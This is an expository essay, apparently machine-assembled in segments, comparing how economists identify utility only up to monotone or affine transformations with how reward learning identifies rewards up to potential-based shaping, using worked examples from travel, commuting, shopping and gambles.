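# Knowing preferences only up to a transformation: ordinal utility and reward shaping compared

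## What it means to know preferences only up to a transformation

A utility function assigns a number to each of a person's options, with higher numbers for the options the person likes better. A reward function, its counterpart in machine learning, assigns a number to each step a person or program takes, and the aim is to collect a large total over time. Economists estimate utility functions from what people buy, while computer scientists infer reward functions from demonstrations of a task or from people's comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to revealed preference, the economists' notion of inferring preferences from choices.

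Many functions fit the same choices, so neither method normally recovers a single one. At some point, further choices of the same kind stop narrowing the set of candidates, and any function left in the set can be turned into any other by a certain kind of transformation. To know preferences only up to a transformation is to know this set without knowing which member is the true function. Knowing the set is enough for some decisions but falls far short for others.

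### Orderings and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking is a preference ordering. An ordering may contain ties, but it must be complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitive means that if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok and Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam. Philosophers dispute completeness more readily when the options are very different. Some people may be unable, for example, to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

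A utility function u represents the ordering if u(A) ≤ u(B) holds exactly when the person finds B at least as good as A. For a finite list of options, such a function exists whenever the ordering is complete and transitive. One way to build it is to assign each option the number of options it is at least as good as. (With infinitely many options, such as all possible baskets of goods, economists usually add a continuity condition.) Any other numbers that rank the options in the same order represent the ordering equally well.

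| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Gap from Amsterdam to Bangkok, divided by gap from Bangkok to Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 3/4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4u + 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| v | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |

Going from u to v is a monotone transformation, meaning any strictly increasing relabelling of the utility values. In general, monotone transformations preserve only the order of the options. Going from u to 4u + 1 is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies by a positive constant and then adds a constant. Every positive affine transformation is monotone, but it also preserves the ratios of utility differences in the last column. Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's up to Cardiff's under both u and 4u + 1, but only a quarter of the way under v.

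Information about order alone is ordinal, while information about the relative size of differences is cardinal. Decision theorists usually get cardinal information by asking about lotteries. Suppose the person values lotteries by their average utility and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then u fits the answer, but v does not.

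### Rewards, returns and shaping

A holiday is one choice. Much of what people and machines do is a sequence of choices in which each one alters what is possible next, and the usual model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, transition dynamics (the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It also includes a starting state, or a probability for each possible one. The reward R(s, a, s′) is the number attached to the single step from state s to state s′ by action a. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a whole history:

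G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

Suppose a commuter has to get from home to the office. Walking directly to the office takes one step, with reward 4. Taking the train takes two steps, an unpleasant walk to the station with reward −1 and then a comfortable ride with reward 12. To keep the arithmetic short, let the discount factor γ be 1/2, which is much lower than in most applications. Walking to the office has a return of 4 and taking the train has a return of −1 + ½ × 12 = 5, so the optimal policy is to take the train.

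Now consider a different reward function. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy alone. One was familiar from utility theory, the positive linear transformation. To it they added potential-based shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the potential, is any function of the state that equals zero in states where the process ends. Shaping rewards the learning program for entering a state with high potential and takes that reward back when the program leaves. The interest in shaping was practical. Engineers often add rewards during training to guide a program, and some of these rewards had taught programs the wrong behaviour.

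Give the commuter's home a potential of 2, the station 10 and the office 0.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office on foot | 4 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |
| Home to station | −1 | −1 + 5 − 2 = 2 |
| Station to office by train | 12 | 12 + 0 − 10 = 2 |

Under R the commuter hates the trudge and loves the train, but under R′ every step is equally pleasant. Walking has a return of 2 under R′ and the train route has a return of 2 + ½ × 2 = 3, so the train route is still better by 1. Both returns are 2 lower than under R because the starting state has a potential of 2. In general, shaping changes the return of every full history from the same starting state by the same amount. The proof that shaping preserves optimal policies belongs with the case of an agent planning in a known environment.

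A positive affine transformation preserves preferences when applied to utilities, but it may not when applied to the rewards of individual steps. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant is safe, since it multiplies every return by the same constant. Adding a constant to every reward can change which option is best. If we subtract 3 from each of the commuter's steps under R, walking has a return of 1 and the train route has a return of −4 + ½ × 9 = ½. The commuter should now walk, because the deduction applies twice on the train route and only once on the walk. In a process that never ended, the deduction would apply equally often in every history and the choice would not change. A utility is assigned to a whole option, so its closest counterpart in a Markov decision process is the return, not the reward of a single step.

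Rewards can also vary with chance outcomes without changing behaviour. If the train is on time on half of all days and late on the other half, a reward of 12 on every ride has the same average as a reward of 20 when it is on time and 4 when it is late, and the expected return depends only on that average. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) use the term S′-redistribution for changing rewards across possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each state and action fixed.

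### What unlimited data would settle

An observer who watches the commuter for a week will be unsure about many things because a week is short. This uncertainty is estimation error, and it shrinks with more observations. Identification concerns the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited observations. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how econometricians use the term "identification", treats it as logically prior to estimation, because if two values of an unknown quantity imply the same distribution of data, no estimator can be relied on to converge to the right one. Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, gives the definition that statisticians roughly agree on for standard models. A parameter is identifiable if no two values of it generate the same probability distribution of data.

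Lewbel gives the example of a survey that records only the share of their budget that people spend on food. With enough respondents, the average food share can be estimated as precisely as anyone likes. But the average share spent on clothing could still be anything from zero to whatever food leaves over, and a larger survey would not narrow that range.

Rewards are in the same position. Suppose the commuter follows a soft-optimal policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. At a standard noise setting, the probability of heading for the station is e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴) under R and e³/(e³ + e²) under R′, both about 73 per cent. Ten mornings might show six trips to the station or nine, but ten thousand would show very nearly 73 per cent, and an observer who knows the noise setting could then work out that the train route is worth 1 more than walking.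 No number of mornings would distinguish R from R′, because the probabilities depend only on the difference in value between the two actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces the general problem to this feature of soft-optimal choice, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that a better estimator cannot fix the problem because it lies in the model.

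In real datasets, the two kinds of uncertainty occur together. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures reward ambiguity by the volume of the set of reward functions consistent with a dataset. Each new piece of feedback can shrink that set or leave it unchanged. The identification problem itself is the ambiguity that remains no matter how much more feedback of the same kind is collected.

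The set of utility or reward functions that cannot be told apart using a given kind of data is an equivalence class. If a certain kind of transformation turns any member into any other, the data identify the function up to that transformation. Researchers often pick one member by convention, for instance by setting one payoff to zero. This normalisation makes the answer unique without adding any information about the person. Lewbel calls a normalisation free if it leaves the economically meaningful quantities unaffected, and gives a case where the same step is free for one purpose but not for another. In a model of yes-or-no purchases, an analyst can fix the scale of the underlying index at will if the only aim is to predict how often people say yes, but not if the index is to be read as the number of dollars people would pay, since doubling the scale would double the dollars.

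### A test for whether the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues turned this dependence on use into a definition. Let R be the true reward function. Treat the data as a function f of it, so that f(R) is everything a certain kind of observation would reveal if it went on for ever: the commuter's daily route, say, or the exact frequency of each route. Treat the decision as another function g, so that g(R) is the decision that would be right if R were the true reward. The decision is safe exactly when, for every pair of reward functions,

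f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If the condition holds, the decision tolerates the ambiguity of the data, so a learner can choose any reward function that fits the data, however far from the true one, and still reach the decision the true reward would have led to. If it fails, there are two reward functions that produce identical data but require different decisions, and anyone who has only the data must make the wrong decision for at least one of them. The definition works equally well with utility functions in place of R₁ and R₂.

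The three cities show that the same ambiguity can be harmless for one decision and matter for another. Suppose we know only the person's ranking, so that u and v from the first table belong to the same equivalence class. If a travel agent has to book one trip, every function in the class recommends Cardiff, so the ambiguity is harmless. But if the agent already holds a ticket to Bangkok for this client and may swap it for a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, the ranking doesn't determine whether the agent should swap. The coin toss has an expected utility of 1/2 under both u and v. Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 under u, so the agent should keep the ticket, but 1/4 under v, so the agent should swap it.

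The same is true of reward shaping. The commuter's choice of route is the same whether the reward is R or R′. But suppose an employer wants to give staff a coffee voucher for each leg of the journey that they dislike, meaning each step with a reward below zero. The walk to the station earns a voucher under R, but no leg earns one under R′, and the employer cannot tell from any record of the commuter's routes which reward is right.

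Whether g tolerates a transformation also depends on what g returns. It tolerates any monotone transformation if it returns the name of the best city, but not even an affine one if it returns that city's utility, since Cardiff scores 1 under u and 5 under 4u + 1. g may also return a counterfactual prediction of behaviour or welfare after payoffs, options or dynamics change. The data then come from a different environment from the one that matters for the decision.

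The same condition also orders data sources by ambiguity. If a second kind of data replaces the decision g, the condition means that the first kind is no more ambiguous than the second. For example, a perfectly consistent commuter's record shows only that the train is better than walking, while a soft-optimal commuter's record shows how often each route is taken. If the reward of the train ride rises from 12 to 20, the consistent commuter still takes the train every day, but the soft-optimal commuter goes from taking it 73 per cent of the time to more than 99 per cent. The frequencies also show which route is taken more often, so the soft-optimal record contains everything in the consistent one and more. Skalse and colleagues point out the slightly odd result that errors can make a chooser more informative if the error rate depends on how much is at stake.

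Anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source itself, so if the data are too ambiguous for a decision, processing them will not make them sufficient. Some pairs of sources cannot be ranked by ambiguity, because each distinguishes reward functions that the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining such a pair always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone.

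The test assumes that f correctly describes how choices arise from rewards. Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal, or soft-optimal in exactly the way the formula requires. A decision can therefore pass the test and still go wrong because the demonstrator was choosing by some other rule.

The amount of ambiguity is also not much of a guide to whether it affects a decision. Skalse and Abate propose measuring an equivalence class by its diameter, the greatest distance between any two of its members, but they caution that a single size cannot capture the structure of the ambiguity. In the travel agent's problem, multiplying every utility by a million changes the numbers greatly but alters neither of the agent's decisions. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, moving Bangkok from 0.499 to 0.501 reverses the decision about the coin toss. For a shopping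 basket, a robot or a language model, the questions are therefore what the data leave undetermined and whether the decision depends on it.

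## A consumer choosing what to buy

A shopper has 12 dollars to spend on apples at 1 dollar each and loaves of bread at 2 dollars each. If the utility of x apples and y loaves is u = xy, the best basket is 6 apples and 3 loaves, with a utility of 18. Eight apples and 2 loaves cost the same but have a utility of only 16, as do 4 apples and 4 loaves. If the utility is ln(xy) instead, the 18 becomes 2.89 and the 16 becomes 2.77, but the shopper still buys 6 apples and 3 loaves. Economists now treat the two functions as equivalent descriptions of the same shopper. When utility entered the theory of prices in the 1870s, however, it meant an amount of satisfaction, so at most one of the two functions could have been correct.

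### From amounts of satisfaction to a ranking

William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras explained prices by marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from a little more of a good. *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* (Moscati, 2005) describes Jevons's version, in which people trade until the ratio of two goods' marginal utilities equals the rate at which the goods exchange. The shopper with u = xy fits this rule. At 6 apples and 3 loaves, the marginal utility of apples is 3 and that of bread is 6, and a loaf costs twice as much as an apple. Jevons also assumed that a good's marginal utility falls as a person gets more of it and doesn't depend on the quantities of other goods.

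Nobody had a unit of utility. Jevons admitted that utility could not be measured but still wrote it as a numerical function. Moscati (2011) argues that Jevons, Menger and Walras all understood measurement as finding the ratio of a thing to a unit, as with lengths. Cardinal utility requires less today, since it allows any positive affine transformation, and these can change the ratio of one basket's utility to another's. In 1892 Irving Fisher tried to derive a unit from people's choices, but his method worked only if the utilities of different goods were independent. Francis Edgeworth had already dropped that assumption in 1881 and invented indifference curves, lines joining baskets that a person likes equally, to deal with goods whose utilities depend on each other.

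Edgeworth started from measurable utility and derived indifference curves from it. Vilfredo Pareto, Walras's successor at Lausanne, reversed the order. Mornati (2020), in *Vilfredo Pareto*, dates the change to a talk he prepared for a student association in December 1898. Pareto argued that people cannot measure their satisfaction but do know whether a change of basket raises or lowers it. Any function that rises and falls with satisfaction will therefore do, even if its values are partly arbitrary. By 1900 Pareto was starting from choices alone. He imagined a book in which each page lists baskets that a person likes equally, with the pages in order of preference. The page number is then a utility function. For the shopper, 9 apples and 2 loaves, 6 and 3, and 3 and 6 all belong on one page, since each product is 18. Inserting blank pages would change the page numbers but not the shopper's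 choices.

Pareto did not apply the idea consistently. According to Moscati's history, he went on using diminishing marginal utility and a definition of complementary goods that both depend on which numbers are assigned to the scale of preferences. John Hicks and Roy Allen set out to find what could stay. In Hicks and Allen (1934), *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, Hicks insists that Pareto had proved something, not merely changed the vocabulary. An economist can construct a scale of preferences from observed conduct, but cannot derive one particular utility function from that scale. Successive positions on the scale could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and no behaviour would distinguish the two numberings.

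Hicks and Allen then revised demand theory concept by concept. They replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the quantity of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a marginal unit of another. They replaced diminishing marginal utility with the principle that this compensation grows as substitution continues. With 9 apples and 2 loaves, the shopper can give up 3 apples for one more loaf and be no worse off, but giving up another 3 apples then takes three more loaves. This pattern depends only on which baskets the shopper likes equally, so renumbering the utility levels doesn't change it.

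They could also ask how fast the compensation grows, a question that economists working with diminishing marginal utility had rarely dared to ask. They called their measure the elasticity of substitution, and with two goods it gives a formula for how strongly purchases respond to price:

price elasticity = k × income elasticity + (1 − k) × elasticity of substitution

Here k is the share of income spent on the good, and the income elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by one per cent. Every term in the formula can be calculated from the ranking and the budget. The shopper spends half of the 12 dollars on bread and both elasticities on the right are 1, so the price elasticity is also 1. Halving the price of bread therefore doubles purchases, from 3 loaves to 6.

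This theory came more than thirty years after Pareto's talk. Moscati explains the delay by arguing that economists adopt a more realistic assumption about consumers only when they can do so without losing exact results. On that view, economists found the lack of a unit of utility embarrassing but tolerated it until someone had rebuilt demand theory without one.

### Which rankings have a utility function

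Hicks and Allen described preferences by rates of substitution. Gérard Debreu proved in his 1954 representation theorem that if a preference ordering over baskets of divisible goods is complete, transitive and continuous, then some continuous utility function represents it. Continuity means that if basket A is better than basket B, any basket close enough to A is also better than any basket close enough to B.

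If a shopper always prefers more, we can give each basket the number t for which t apples and t loaves would be exactly as good. Such a t exists because small baskets with equal numbers of apples and loaves are worse than the given basket, large ones are better, and continuity rules out a jump from worse to better. If the shopper ranks baskets by the number of apples times the number of loaves, 6 apples and 3 loaves get the number √18, or about 4.24.

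Without continuity, a complete and transitive ordering may have no utility function. An example is the ordering of a consumer who always takes the basket with more apples and looks at the bread only to break ties. Each quantity of apples would need its own interval of utility values to rank the different amounts of bread, and the number line doesn't have room for that many separate intervals.

The theorem usually includes a uniqueness clause. If u represents the ordering, then v also represents it exactly when v = F(u) for some function F that is strictly increasing on the values u takes. If u and v both represent the ordering, baskets with equal u are equally good and have equal v, so v is a function of u. Baskets with higher u are better and have higher v, so that function is strictly increasing. Conversely, any such F preserves the order, so F(u) also represents it. A complete record of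 the ordering therefore identifies utility up to a monotone transformation.

### Why the purchase does not change

The shopper buys the affordable basket that ranks highest. Relabelling changes neither the ranking nor what is affordable, so it cannot change the purchase. This argument needs no calculus and covers every strictly increasing F. With calculus, one can also see what happens to the marginal utilities on which the older theory rested. Let v = F(u), with F′ positive, and write subscripts for partial derivatives. By the chain rule,

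vₓ / v_y = F′(u)uₓ / F′(u)u_y = uₓ / u_y

Transforming a utility function multiplies both marginal utilities by the derivative of the transformation, which cancels from their ratio, the marginal rate of substitution. For u = xy, this ratio is y/x. The shopper's best basket is where the ratio equals the ratio of the prices, y/x = 1/2, and the whole budget is spent, x + 2y = 12, so x = 6 and y = 3. Taking logarithms divides both marginal utilities by xy. At this basket they fall from 3 and 6 to 1/6 and 1/3, but their ratio is still 1/2, so the best basket doesn't change.

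If the price of bread falls from 2 dollars to 1, the shopper buys 6 apples and 6 loaves. Utility rises from 18 to 36 under xy, a gain of 18, but under ln(xy) the gain is ln 36 − ln 18, or about 0.69. A government cannot use either figure to judge whether the price cut was worth its cost.

Economists instead use a money measure called the compensating variation, which is the amount of income the shopper could lose after the price cut and be exactly as well off as before. That requires a basket with xy = 18. With both prices at 1 dollar, the cheapest such basket has √18 of each good and costs about 8.49 dollars, so the compensating variation is 12 − 8.49, or about 3.51 dollars. Under the logarithm, the shopper needs a basket with ln(xy) = ln 18. The same baskets meet this condition, so the answer is again 3.51 dollars.

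The same reasoning applies to any money measure defined only in terms of prices, income and being equally well off. Another is the equivalent variation, the extra income that would have made the shopper as well off as the price cut did if bread had stayed at 2 dollars. It is about 4.97 dollars under both functions. The difference between 3.51 and 4.97 dollars comes from valuing the same improvement at different prices, not from the choice of utility function.

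### What relabelling removes

Suppose the price of bread then halves again, to 50 cents, and the shopper buys 6 apples and 12 loaves. The four functions in the table are increasing transformations of one another, so they all predict the same three purchases and a compensating variation of 3.51 dollars for each price cut.

| Utility function | Gain from first price cut | Gain from second price cut | Marginal utility of apples as apples increase | Effect of more bread on the marginal utility of apples |
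|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 18 | 36 | constant | raises it |
| (xy)² | 972 | 3,888 | rises | raises it |
| ln(xy) | 0.69 | 0.69 | falls | none |
| −1/(xy) | 0.028 | 0.014 | falls | lowers it |

The ordering doesn't determine whether the shopper gained more from the second price cut than from the first. The second gain is twice the first under xy, equal to it under ln(xy), and half of it under −1/(xy). The equal compensating variations don't settle the question either, because a dollar may not bring the same satisfaction once bread is cheaper.

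Diminishing marginal utility goes for the same reason. The marginal utility of apples is constant, rising or falling depending on the function, while the shopper behaves identically throughout. So does the definition of complementary goods that Edgeworth and Pareto shared, under which two goods are complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other and competitive if it lowers it. Apples and bread would be complementary under xy, independent under ln(xy) and competitive under −1/(xy). Allen, who wrote the mathematical half of the 1934 article, *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*, located the trouble in the second derivative:

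vₓ_y = F′(u)uₓ_y + F″(u)uₓu_y

The first term keeps the sign it had under u, but the second depends on the curvature of F, which is arbitrary, and can outweigh the first. Evgeny Slutsky had similarly concluded in 1915 that the signs of utility's second derivatives cannot be inferred from people's conduct.

Hicks and Allen's replacement definition requires at least three goods, because with only two, each must be a substitute for the other. Suppose a person substitutes butter for other things and ends up no better or worse off. If bread consumption rises along with butter, at the expense of the rest, bread is complementary with butter. This definition still holds after relabelling, but it describes what people buy together rather than how one good affects the enjoyment of another.

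### What purchases reveal about the ranking

So far the shopper's ordering has been given, but an economist who sees only purchases must work it out from them. In the best case, the economist knows the whole demand function, meaning the basket the shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income. This shopper always spends half their income on each good, so they would choose a basket of x apples and y loaves when the price of apples divided by the price of bread is y/x. That ratio is the steepness of the indifference curve at that basket, and the economist can find it for every basket. Joining up the slopes gives the curves along which xy is constant. The economist therefore recovers all the indifference curves and their order, but not the utility numbers attached to them.

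With three or more goods, the slopes at different points may not fit together into indifference surfaces. Hicks and Allen knew of the extra conditions needed, which economists call integrability conditions. Even when one ordering fits the demand function, others may fit it too. Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, gave conditions under which demand determines the ordering uniquely. Preferences must be continuous and strictly convex, the consumer must want more of everything, and demand must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how abruptly it can respond to income.

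No one has ever observed a whole demand function. Real records are finite, and the central result about them is Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give its modern form. A purchase reveals that the chosen basket is at least as good as any other basket the shopper could have afforded. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, bars cycles. If a chain of purchases reveals that A is at least as good as B, the shopper must never have bought B when A would have cost less. The theorem is that a finite record satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and increasing utility function could have produced it. It is also equivalent to the existence of a number Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases

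Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼpⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the basket bought and pⱼ · (xᵢ − xⱼ) is how much more basket i costs than basket j at the prices of purchase j. One can read Uᵢ as the utility of the basket and λᵢ as the utility of an extra dollar at the time.

Take the shopper's first two purchases. Basket A, 6 apples and 3 loaves, cost 12 dollars when bread was at 2 dollars, and basket B, 6 apples and 6 loaves, cost 12 when bread was at 1 dollar. B would have cost 18 at the old prices and A only 9 at the new ones, so the record reveals that B is better and there is no cycle. With both λs set to 1, the inequalities require only that B's utility exceed A's by between 3 and 6. Setting A's utility to 0 and B's to 5 gives the function

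w(x, y) = min(x + 2y − 12, x + y − 7)

Under w, A is a best buy at the old prices and B at the new ones, but w is not a relabelling of xy. Basket C, with 3 apples and 5 loaves, is worse than A under xy (15 against 18) but better under w (1 against 0). (The shopper with utility w is indifferent among several best baskets, but slightly curved indifference curves would remove the ties without changing how A and C rank.) A charity that had to send the shopper either A or C could not decide from these two purchases. Finite data leave a larger equivalence class than the one in the uniqueness clause, and the decision may depend on which ordering is right.

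The two purchases no longer determine the money measures either. For the first price cut, the compensating variation is 3.51 dollars under xy but 5 under w, and the purchases show only that it lies between 3 and 6. It must be at least 3 because the old basket now costs 3 dollars less. It can't be more than 6 because every basket as good as A would have cost at least 12 dollars at the old prices, and so costs at least 6 at the new ones. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) uses similar reasoning to test purchase records for consistency, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility.

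More purchases tighten such bounds. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, credit Mas-Colell with later showing, in 1978, that orderings fitted to a growing and sufficiently varied set of purchases converge to the true one under similar conditions. They prove a counterpart for choices between pairs of options. Some restriction on preferences is unavoidable, because a person who was indifferent between everything could have made any choices. Their main restriction is local strictness, which requires that whenever one option is at least as good as another, the person strictly prefers one option to the other in some nearby pair. Their result holds even when people make mistakes, provided that they choose the better option more than half the time. An early version, *Preference Identification* (2018), warns that estimating utilities differs from estimating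 preferences, because an economist can approximate a given utility function arbitrarily closely only by carefully selecting among the functions that fit.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that if any utility function fits the purchases in Afriat's setting, a continuous, concave and increasing one does too, so a finite record of purchases cannot show that a shopper's utility function lacks any of these properties. Passing GARP may also be weak evidence that the shopper has a consistent ranking at all. Crawford and Tian measure what share of all possible ways of spending the budgets satisfies the axiom. In their example with two budgets, the share is about 82 per cent with two goods and 95 per cent with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases and under mild conditions on prices, the share that fails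 shrinks exponentially as goods are added. These are shares of possible behaviour, not of real shoppers, but they imply that someone choosing at random among a supermarket's many goods would nearly always pass a test based on a few purchases.

### Did ordinalism cost economics anything?

Edgeworth thought economists would lose a lot by giving up measurable utility, because existing theories of public finance and of settling industrial disputes relied on it. Hicks and Allen replied that economists could build more general theories and recover the old ones as special cases by adding an explicit ethical postulate. The reply is fair, but it implies that a preference ordering alone would not support the old conclusions. For example, the argument for taxing the rich more heavily because an extra dollar brings them less satisfaction depends on both diminishing marginal utility of income and a comparison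 of satisfaction between people.

The economist David Friedman, in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, accepts that Hicks, building on Pareto, showed that an ordering could do everything economists had been doing with numbers. He still prefers cardinal utility, partly because he says it can handle choice under uncertainty and ordinal utility cannot. He seems to concede too much to the ordinalists. An ordering is provably enough for purchases at known prices and for the compensating variation, but economists had also been using utility to classify goods as complementary and to argue about taxes. For those uses, Hicks and Allen either changed the question or required a further premise.

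Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Moscati, in *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, traces cardinal utility in its present sense to a discussion that Pareto began about whether people can rank transitions between baskets as well as the baskets themselves. Suppose the shopper reports that the two cuts in the price of bread were equally welcome. Of the four functions in the table, only ln(xy) is consistent with this report. With enough consistent reports of this kind, utility would be known up to a positive affine transformation. Slutsky was similarly willing to use introspection to tell which goods are complementary. An economist who admits only purchases as data must reject these reports, and then loses nothing by relabelling utility, because purchases never contained information about how transitions rank.

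Another way to get a scale is to require that utility be a sum of separate terms, one for each good. The function ln x + ln y meets this requirement, but xy does not. Under standard conditions, the additive functions that represent a given ordering are all positive affine transformations of one another, so the requirement fixes the ratios of utility differences. But a shopper with utility xy buys the same baskets as one with utility ln x + ln y. Unless there is an independent reason to think that satisfaction adds up across goods, the requirement is a normalisation, and the equal gains of 0.69 in the table result from choosing it.

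## A person choosing between gambles

The shopper buys the same basket under xy and ln(xy), and knows what it will contain. Suppose instead that someone must choose between 49 dollars for certain and a coin toss that pays 100 dollars or nothing. If this person's utility is the square root of the money, the sure sum has a utility of 7 and the coin toss has an average utility of 5, so the person should take the 49 dollars. If utility is the number of dollars, the coin toss is better, with an average utility of 50 against 49. Squaring the first function gives the second, which is a monotone transformation, so both rank amounts of money in the same order. As with the travel agent's ticket to Bangkok, the ranking alone does not settle the choice.

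Both functions date from the 18th century. Early writers on probability valued a gamble at its average payoff. In 1713 Nicholas Bernoulli devised a game that pays 2ⁿ dollars if a coin first lands heads on the nth toss. Its average payoff is infinite, yet most people would sell the right to play it for a small sum. Fishburn (1988) recounts in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* that Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728 to average the square root of the payoff instead, which values the game at a little under 6 dollars. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli, Nicholas's cousin, proposed averaging the logarithm of the player's total wealth.

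A ranking of sums of money settles some choices between gambles. A coin toss that pays 50 or 100 dollars is better than a sure 49 under every strictly increasing utility function. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every x, its chance of paying x dollars or less is no higher than the other's, and for some x it is lower. All strictly increasing utility functions agree about two different gambles exactly when one dominates the other, so a ranking alone settles only these cases. Knowing that utility is strictly concave (each extra dollar adds less than the one before) settles more of them. Everyone with such a utility function prefers a sure 50 dollars to a coin toss that pays 0 or 100. Concavity doesn't settle the choice between that toss and a sure 49, because someone whose utility curve is almost straight would still take the toss.

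### Getting a scale from a ranking of gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in their 1944 book on game theory how to obtain utilities that can be averaged. They asked for nothing more than a ranking, but the ranking had to cover gambles as well as prizes. Their proof appeared in the second edition, in 1947. Fishburn uses a later and tidier version of their axioms. Write λP + (1 − λ)R for the gamble that leads to gamble P with probability λ and to gamble R otherwise. For all gambles P, Q and R:

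- Order: the ranking of gambles is complete and transitive.
- Independence: if P is better than Q, then λP + (1 − λ)R is better than λQ + (1 − λ)R for every λ above 0 and below 1.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture of P and R is worse than Q.

Expected utility theory relies most on the independence axiom, which has also drawn most of the criticism. *Retrospectives* (Moscati, 2016) describes the economist Paul Samuelson as at first a severe critic of expected utility. By 1952 he was defending independence with an argument that *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) reconstructs. Suppose a coin toss gives you R on tails whichever option you pick, and P or Q on heads, depending on your choice. Tails gives you no reason to favour either option, so you should choose as if the coin had already landed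 heads. R cannot complement P or Q the way butter complements bread, because people eat bread and butter together but get only one outcome of a coin toss.

The theorem is that a ranking satisfies the three axioms exactly when some function u on prizes makes P better than Q if and only if

Σ p(x)u(x) > Σ q(x)u(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of prize x under the two gambles. This covers gambles with finitely many possible prizes; Fishburn gives further axioms for the rest.

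Each prize's utility comes from comparing it with a chance at the best prize. Suppose the prizes run from 0 to 100 dollars. By continuity and independence, each sum is exactly as good as a gamble that pays 100 dollars with one particular probability and nothing otherwise. We take that probability as the sum's utility. For the person with the square-root function, 25 dollars is as good as a 50 per cent chance of 100, and 49 dollars is as good as a 70 per cent chance. Consider a coin toss between 25 and 49 dollars. Independence lets us replace each prize with the equivalent chance of 100, which gives an overall chance of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.6. The coin toss is worth 36 dollars to this person, because 36 dollars is also as good as a 60 per cent chance. Every gamble reduces in this way to a single chance of the best prize, which equals the gamble's average utility.

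In practice, analysts often keep the probability at one half and vary the money. Machina (1990) describes the procedure in *Choice Under Uncertainty*. The analyst sets the utility of 0 dollars at 0 and that of 100 dollars at 1, then asks what sure sum would be as good as a coin toss between them. If the person answers 25 dollars, that sum has a utility of ½. The analyst then asks the same question about a coin toss between 25 and 100 dollars. This person answers 56.25 dollars, which therefore has a utility of ¾, and further questions fill in the curve. Setting the first two utilities is a normalisation, and by the uniqueness clause of the theorem, the person's preferences then determine all the others.

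### Why only affine transformations remain

Suppose u and v are utility functions on prizes, and ranking all gambles by average u gives the same order as ranking them by average v. Then v = au + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

If u is constant, the person is indifferent between all prizes, so v is constant too and the claim is trivial. Otherwise pick a good prize G and a bad prize B with u(G) > u(B). A sure prize counts as a gamble, so v(G) > v(B) as well. Define

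a = [v(G) − v(B)] / [u(G) − u(B)] and b = v(B) − a·u(B).

Then a is positive, and v = au + b holds at G and at B. Let Z be any other prize, and suppose first that u(Z) lies between u(B) and u(G), or equals one of them. Some probability λ satisfies

u(Z) = λu(G) + (1 − λ)u(B),

which means that Z is exactly as good as a gamble with probability λ of G and otherwise B. Since v ranks gambles in the same order, it must make them equal too:

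v(Z) = λv(G) + (1 − λ)v(B) = λ[au(G) + b] + (1 − λ)[au(B) + b] = au(Z) + b.

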